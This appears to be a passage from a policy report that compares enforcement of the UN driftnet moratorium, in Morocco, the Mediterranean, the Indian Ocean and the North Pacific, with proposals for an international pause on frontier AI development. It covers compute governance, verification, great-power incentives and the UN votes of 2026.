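Morocco adopted a law against driftnets in 2008 and officially phased them out in 2010 with EU and American money, but they were back in Tangier by June 2014, according to EU Reporter's *Oceana reveals illegal driftnet fishing in Morocco*. The Environmental Justice Foundation, a British campaign group, counted 370 Moroccan driftnet vessels in 2004 and 846 in 2024, according to European Interest's *New investigation reveals systemic illegal driftnet fishing in Moroccan waters*. Mongabay's *Seeking swordfish, catching dolphins and whales* (2026) gives the 2024 count as 843. The foundation saw the boats in Moroccan and Spanish waters, where the UN moratorium does not apply but regional rules do. Much of the swordfish catch goes to the EU, mostly through Spain. In its reply, published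 by ICCAT (2025), Morocco said it had fined the vessels concerned and held them in port for about a month.

ICCAT, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, also regulates tuna and swordfish fishing in the Mediterranean. It banned driftnets there in 2003 but never defined them, and it prohibited only using the nets, not carrying them, so an inspector who finds one aboard has trouble proving an offence. In 2025 the EU, Morocco and South Korea backed a stricter text, which failed for lack of consensus. South Korea had been the last of the Asian driftnet powers to accept the UN moratorium. The Environmental Justice Foundation told Mongabay that the objections to the stricter text had come from the United States, the moratorium's original sponsor. The EU presented a revised proposal in June 2026 and hoped it would be adopted that November.

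NOAA Fisheries' *Report on IUU Fishing, Bycatch, and Shark Catch* records that in 2026 the United States identified Morocco and five other countries for illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing, a category much broader than driftnetting.

### The Indian Ocean and the later binding rules

The moratorium had the least effect in the Indian Ocean. European tuna crews reported dense concentrations of Iranian driftnetters there in 2009 and estimated that their nets were 6 to 10 kilometres long. The National Marine Fisheries Service reported that Pakistani boats routinely set 10 to 12 kilometres of net and travelled as far as Madagascar. It also cited an industry-backed conservation foundation, which believed that none of the driftnet fleets in the northern Indian Ocean complied with the moratorium.

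The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, the region's treaty body for tuna, responded in 2009 with a ban on nets longer than 2.5 kilometres on the high seas. It planned to review the ban in 2012, then postponed the review to 2013. The review had still not taken place in 2014 because the commission had not budgeted for it. In 2015 the commission decided to wait until its members had supplied enough information. In 2016 the conservation group Sea Shepherd reported Chinese vessels driftnetting there, and China took action against some of them.

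The 2009 ban was one of several regional rules that gave parts of the UN's recommendation legal force:

| Where | Binding rule | From |
|---|---|---|
| South Pacific | Wellington convention on long driftnets | 1991 |
| EU vessels | 2.5-kilometre limit, then a ban on driftnetting for tuna, swordfish and similar species | 1992, 2002 |
| Mediterranean | ICCAT ban on driftnetting for large migratory species | 2003 |
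| Western and central Pacific high seas | Regional tuna commission's ban on large-scale driftnets | 2008 |
| Indian Ocean high seas | Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's ban on large-scale driftnets | 2009 |

The two ocean-wide bans came more than 15 years after the worldwide moratorium, when the big fleets had already been gone for a decade and a half. The western Pacific rule helped enforcement the most, because members of that commission may board and inspect one another's vessels on the high seas. American crews no longer needed a separate agreement with each flag state.

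### Why the fleets complied

Neither legal force nor fleet size explains which fleets complied. Italian boats broke a binding European limit, while the Asian fleets followed a recommendation. Italy's fleet was also nearly as large as the three Asian squid fleets combined.

American market power explains more. Taiwan announced its phase-out four months before the Assembly adopted the full moratorium, but in the same month that the US Senate approved an import ban. Some Taiwanese fishing companies later argued that the moratorium did not apply to them because Taiwan was not a UN member. On 18 October 1991, while the Assembly's committee was considering the rival drafts, Bush told Congress that he was deferring sanctions against South Korea and Taiwan, so both still faced the threat of sanctions. The Italian case also fits this explanation. Italy's government had not ended the fishery despite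 European law and repeated inspections, but it agreed to do so within four months of being identified by the United States. Iran, by contrast, was already under an American trade embargo and had no comparable market to lose.

Italy also shows the limits of that power, because the government gave in to pressure well before its fishermen complied. Italy's fleet was harder to control than the Asian fleets. The Asian vessels worked far from home for months at a time under government licences, and since 1989 many had carried observers and satellite transmitters. A ministry could stop most of them by refusing to renew their licences. Italy's boats were small and scattered among many harbours, and their owners could claim to be using a short, legal net.

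Compensation made it easier to stop driftnetting, but Morocco's experience suggests that a phase-out does not last without enforcement. Foreign money paid for Morocco's phase-out, but the nets were back four years later because foreign buyers still wanted swordfish. Other fishing methods probably also made stopping easier. Squid crews could return to jigging, and Japan could move its newer boats into other fisheries. But the Asian fleets did not leave simply because driftnetting had become unprofitable. Of the 21 driftnetters that patrols intercepted in the North Pacific from 2003 to 2016, 18 carried squid, tuna, sharks or other fish and no salmon. The National Marine Fisheries Service attributed this partly to a strong squid market.

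Reputation is the hardest influence to measure. Japan risked losing customers as well as allies when it gave way in 1991, so the effect of reputation is hard to separate from that of trade. Years of criticism at the UN had little effect on Italy's fleet. Morocco has campaigned for stricter rules at ICCAT while hundreds of its boats carried driftnets, which suggests that concern for reputation affects what governments say more than how their fleets fish.

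The resolution mattered, but its effect depended on American pressure. It gave every government the same deadline and definition of what had to stop, and even Taiwan's phase-out date, July 1992, closely matched the one the Assembly had first set in 1989. It also gave the United States a common standard to enforce. Congress wrote the 1992 Act to implement the resolution, the boarding agreement with China cites it in its title, and the United States identified Italy for violating it. Without this standard, American threats would have looked like one country imposing its own fishing policy on its competitors. But the Asian governments would have had much less reason to meet the deadline if the United States had not made those threats. We cannot tell how much the resolution and the threats each contributed in the North Pacific, because the fleets there faced both at once.

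## The argument for an AI pause on the same model, 2023 to 2026

The driftnet moratorium should appeal to anyone who wants AI development to stop quickly, because the Asian fleets stopped without a worldwide treaty. A search of writings on an AI pause found none that cites the moratorium, though some may exist. The argument tested below is therefore this report's reconstruction.

Advocates of a pause mostly cite treaties. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, a list of precedents from the campaign group PauseAI, includes the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The closest precedent on the list to the driftnet resolution is the UN's non-binding 2005 declaration against human cloning. PauseAI says that 60 countries have since banned human cloning fully or partly, and that it knows of no verified human clone. It suggests that many separate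 national bans might also hold back other dangerous technologies. But human cloning was not an established business, whereas the driftnet fleets were landing large catches when they stopped.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected dozens of cases in which governments or inventors held back from a technology. They range from weather weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft but do not include driftnets. Maas thought people underestimate how often such restraint has happened, but found that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated bans possible. The writers who use the driftnet precedent work on fisheries. Barraclough's *Seabed Trawling on the High Seas* treats it as a case study for controlling another kind of fishing.

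### The argument in its strongest form

The argument fails at once if it credits the resolution alone, because the Asian governments also faced American trade threats. A stronger version treats the resolution and the threats as parts of one method:

1. In 1991 the General Assembly set a common deadline for ending large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas, and the United States backed it with trade penalties. The three North Pacific squid fleets stopped within about a year, although no worldwide treaty required it.
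2. The method worked because a few governments controlled most of the vessels, other states could check on them, and the fishing states had more to lose by defiance than by stopping.
3. Frontier AI development, the work on the most capable systems, is similar. A few governments have authority over the leading developers, who depend on specialised chips that very few companies can make.
4. More capable AI could do grave and irreversible harm, so governments should not wait for proof of the harm or for a treaty.

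The conclusion is that governments could pause frontier AI within about a year by agreeing on a deadline in the General Assembly and enforcing it through national laws and trade measures. They could negotiate a treaty during the pause.

Parts of this argument have support in print. *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Cleobury, 2024) proposes voluntary moratoria for periods when new arms treaties are unlikely. The fourth premise resembles a position described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals. Two researchers it covers, Miotti and Wasil, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" before they may proceed. Resolution 46/215 placed the same burden on the driftnet states. Another researcher, Righetti, would instead design tests that could convince policymakers an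 AI system is dangerous enough to justify a pause, which is closer to what Japan's ambassador wanted in 1991.

### How fast is a year?

The deadline in resolution 46/215 came 377 days after its adoption and 1,105 days after the adoption of resolution 44/225, which began the process. The table compares these intervals with those for the South Pacific driftnet treaty and for two fast cases described in The Option Space, a newsletter that examined when disasters and warnings have led to international agreements.

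| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Resolution 44/225 to the final driftnet deadline | 1,105 days |
| Resolution 46/215 to the 50 per cent cut in fishing | 193 days |
| Resolution 46/215 to the full halt | 377 days |
| Wellington convention, adoption to entry into force | 539 days |
| Chernobyl accident to two binding nuclear conventions | 5 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 14 months |

Both driftnet intervals are long by the standards of AI. A 1,105-day process that began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would have ended in December 2025, several generations of models later. Leading developers now release new models several times a year, so they could finish more than one generation before a 377-day deadline. Some of the rules would also go out of date in that time. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise the limits on AI training as often as every couple of months, or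 up to about six times in 377 days. Some harms can develop even faster. A Microsoft executive told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that the median time from discovering a security weakness to having a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*.

Advocates could reply that the fishing states needed a year because they had to retire ships and find other work for crews. A pause on new AI systems would leave existing ones running, so it could start much sooner. The closest equivalent in the driftnet case is the Assembly's 1989 recommendation to end further expansion immediately. But it gives the advocates only limited support, because a year later the Assembly was worried about reports that driftnetters were expanding into the Atlantic.

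The table also suggests that treaties need not be slow. The Chernobyl conventions took less than half as long as the driftnet moratorium, although they covered only warning and assistance after accidents and required no state to give up an industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them. The Mine Ban Treaty required more of its members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A resolution can avoid months of ratification, but reluctant powers still need time to change their minds.

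### Finding and watching the developers

The small number of actors favours the advocates' case. Three governments could stop most of the squid fleet, and control over AI is also concentrated. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that only a few companies and their home governments could slow development. PauseAI goes further and argues that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough to pause cutting-edge development because China is far behind. That argument is out of date because the best Chinese models are now only months behind the American ones, so an American pause without China would not hold back development worldwide for long.

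AI training is harder to observe than driftnet fishing. Aircraft crews could film driftnetters at work, and onboard observers could count the catch. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Most proposals therefore regulate compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Chips are physical objects, and the supply of the best ones depends on a few companies. PauseAI points to Nvidia in the United States, which designs the chips; TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them; and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

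These chokepoints make large projects easier to find, but governments would still have to agree on what to forbid. Driftnet rules set a limit of 2.5 kilometres, which inspectors could measure and which has not needed updating. Scholefield and colleagues report proposed training thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, so governments would have to keep lowering any threshold they chose. Unlike driftnets, software and data can also be sent abroad electronically, and Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that they are easy to copy and steal.

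### What developers and states would give up

Squid crews had other ways to fish, and AI companies could keep selling their existing products if a pause covered only new and more capable systems. The treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications. Companies would still lose the future products that investors are paying for, and far more money depends on those than the $770 million a year that Japanese fishermen and processors expected to lose.

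The public would also give up more in an AI pause than it did when driftnetting ended. Consumers lost little then, because other boats still caught squid and tuna. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* warned that a government moratorium would delay benefits in drug development, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and education. PauseAI replies that a pause would not take away products people already use. That meets part of the objection, but a patient waiting for a drug that does not yet exist would still be harmed by the delay. How much that harm should count depends on how great the danger from AI is, and there is no agreed figure for that.

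The largest difference between driftnets and AI is military value. No navy needed driftnets, whereas governments expect AI to affect the balance of power. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that no major power will accept limits in advance while its adversaries may be advancing their own capabilities, openly or in secret. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, there is no clear historical case of major powers holding back from a potent military technology without a ready substitute for it. They also point out that the great powers have never accepted nuclear inspections as intrusive as those other states undergo.

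The advocates' reply is that a weapon that would destroy its owner has no military value. A state that understood the danger would want a ban for its own survival, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a more careful version of this point with a numerical example. Two rival countries can race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or hold back:

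- If your country builds it first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction.
- If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent.
- If neither rushes, the chance is 10 per cent.

A country that expects its rival to race has reason to race too, since getting there first lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent and lets it shape what follows. But if the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, which could easily outweigh the benefit of getting there first. Mutual racing and mutual restraint can therefore both be stable, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

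The numbers are illustrative, and Carlsmith accepts that a government may race anyway if it does not believe in the danger. Belief mattered less in the driftnet case, where Japan gave way because resisting had become damaging to its interests, without any new finding on harm to wildlife. If nobody can put similar pressure on the leading AI states, an AI pause depends much more on persuading them of the danger.

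### Who could penalise whom?

The United States had little to lose by threatening the Asian driftnet states. But the leading AI companies are American, so the United States would have to restrain its own industry before it could credibly ask anyone else to stop.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes revoking chip licences, making chips deactivate themselves when they exceed a limit, and restricting trade with violators. These measures could work against most countries, but China would be much harder to pressure. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so it has less left to withhold, much as the existing embargo on Iran left little to threaten Iranian driftnetters with. China also makes some chips of its own and could retaliate.

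It is also unclear who could penalise the United States. Carlsmith regards the supply chain as a significant source of leverage, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, which control chokepoints in it, both rely on American protection. He also calls restraint between countries the hardest case. Advocates can fairly answer that the two strongest powers would not need a third to police them if each made its restraint conditional on the other's. But each would then need to know what the other was doing, which is again the problem of visibility.

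### The Assembly's other attempts

The General Assembly had tried a moratorium on the use of the oceans before. In December 1969 it declared, in resolution 2574 D, that states and companies must refrain from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international regime was in place. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union and other industrial countries voted against it, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to license American companies to mine the deep seabed. Commercial mining did not follow, but low metal prices and technical difficulties explain that at least as well as the resolution. A majority of states without the technology had tried to restrain the minority closest to having it, and the minority did not consider itself bound.

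Bottom trawling came closer to repeating the driftnet case. Trawlers drag heavy nets across the seabed, and Caddell's *Deep-Sea Bottom Fisheries and the Protection of Seabed Ecosystems* explains that ecosystems there recover slowly from the damage. In the early 2000s campaigners asked the Assembly for a moratorium on bottom trawling on the high seas. Instead, in December 2006 the Assembly adopted resolution 61/105, which asked regional fisheries bodies to assess the fishing by the end of 2008 and either prevent serious harm to vulnerable ecosystems or refuse permission. The Assembly had taken the same conditional approach to driftnets in 1989, but this time no full halt followed two years later.

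The weaker resolutions still had an effect. A speaker at a United Nations discussion of bottom fishing called it "amazing" that non-binding resolutions had produced so much progress across the regional bodies. Those bodies already existed and could write binding rules for their members. AI has no equivalent bodies, so only national governments could carry out a similar resolution on AI.

### The UN and AI in late 2026

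The Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, but it has not called for a pause. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres appealed there for far-reaching, worldwide controls, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), a UN news report carried by Global Issues.

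Calls for restraint grew in September 2026. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted independent verification and common safety limits, Arete News reported in *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details, Stokel-Walker reported. Some campaigners wanted a complete halt. On 30 September the Business and Human Rights Centre published *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. It has also publicised a call from more than 60 civil society organisations and experts for a moratorium on frontier AI.

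Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the panel and the Dialogue, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that any member state could put such a moratorium before the Assembly. But he thought a larger role for the UN would require convincing the American government and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

On 25 November 2026, the Second Committee, where states had negotiated both driftnet resolutions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to an EconoTimes account based on the UN's press release of that day. The text backs the UN as a forum where governments can discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and it also covers support for the panel and the Dialogue. It would not pause anything. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking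 for the EU, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural.

The result shows how far the Assembly is from the consensus of 1991, but it does not measure support for a pause, since many of the objections concerned procedure and wording. Even a lopsided vote may achieve little if the states that matter most oppose it. According to *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE* (Legal AF, 2026), a UN committee voted 163 to 5 on autonomous weapons in November 2026, yet a conference in Geneva that month ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

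### Why treaty advocates want binding terms

Unlike the driftnet resolution, the leading proposal for a halt relies on a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of the plan by Scher and colleagues, is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each party would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence by any means. Each would also accept verification, and would help with, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the agreement from developing or deploying superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also calls for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

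Scholefield and colleagues list three reasons researchers prefer international agreements to national rules alone. The chip supply chain crosses borders, so checking compliance takes cooperation. The harms would also cross borders. Without an agreement, states that feared falling behind could neglect safety. These reasons support cooperation in general, and a resolution could address some of them. The case for binding terms and inspections depends more on how much harm a single violation could do.

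Driftnetting declined enough to spare large numbers of animals even though Italian and Iranian boats carried on. Scher and colleagues think an AI pause could not tolerate such holdouts, because a single superintelligence built by one country outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, a moratorium with the driftnet record of compliance would fail. Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference by giving safety researchers more time. On that view, an imperfect pause has value, provided that more reckless developers do not simply overtake those who obey it.

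Even with a treaty, a great power could stop participating. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had detailed technical rules and sophisticated verification. Russia still suspended its participation before the treaty expired, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts. That paper also compares conditions for relaxing limits on AI and finds little precedent for one of them, a period without AI-related incidents. The driftnet states never had to agree on when their moratorium would end, and few governments wanted the fishery back. Governments that agreed to pause AI would expect to resume, but evaluators cannot yet certify that an advanced system is safe.
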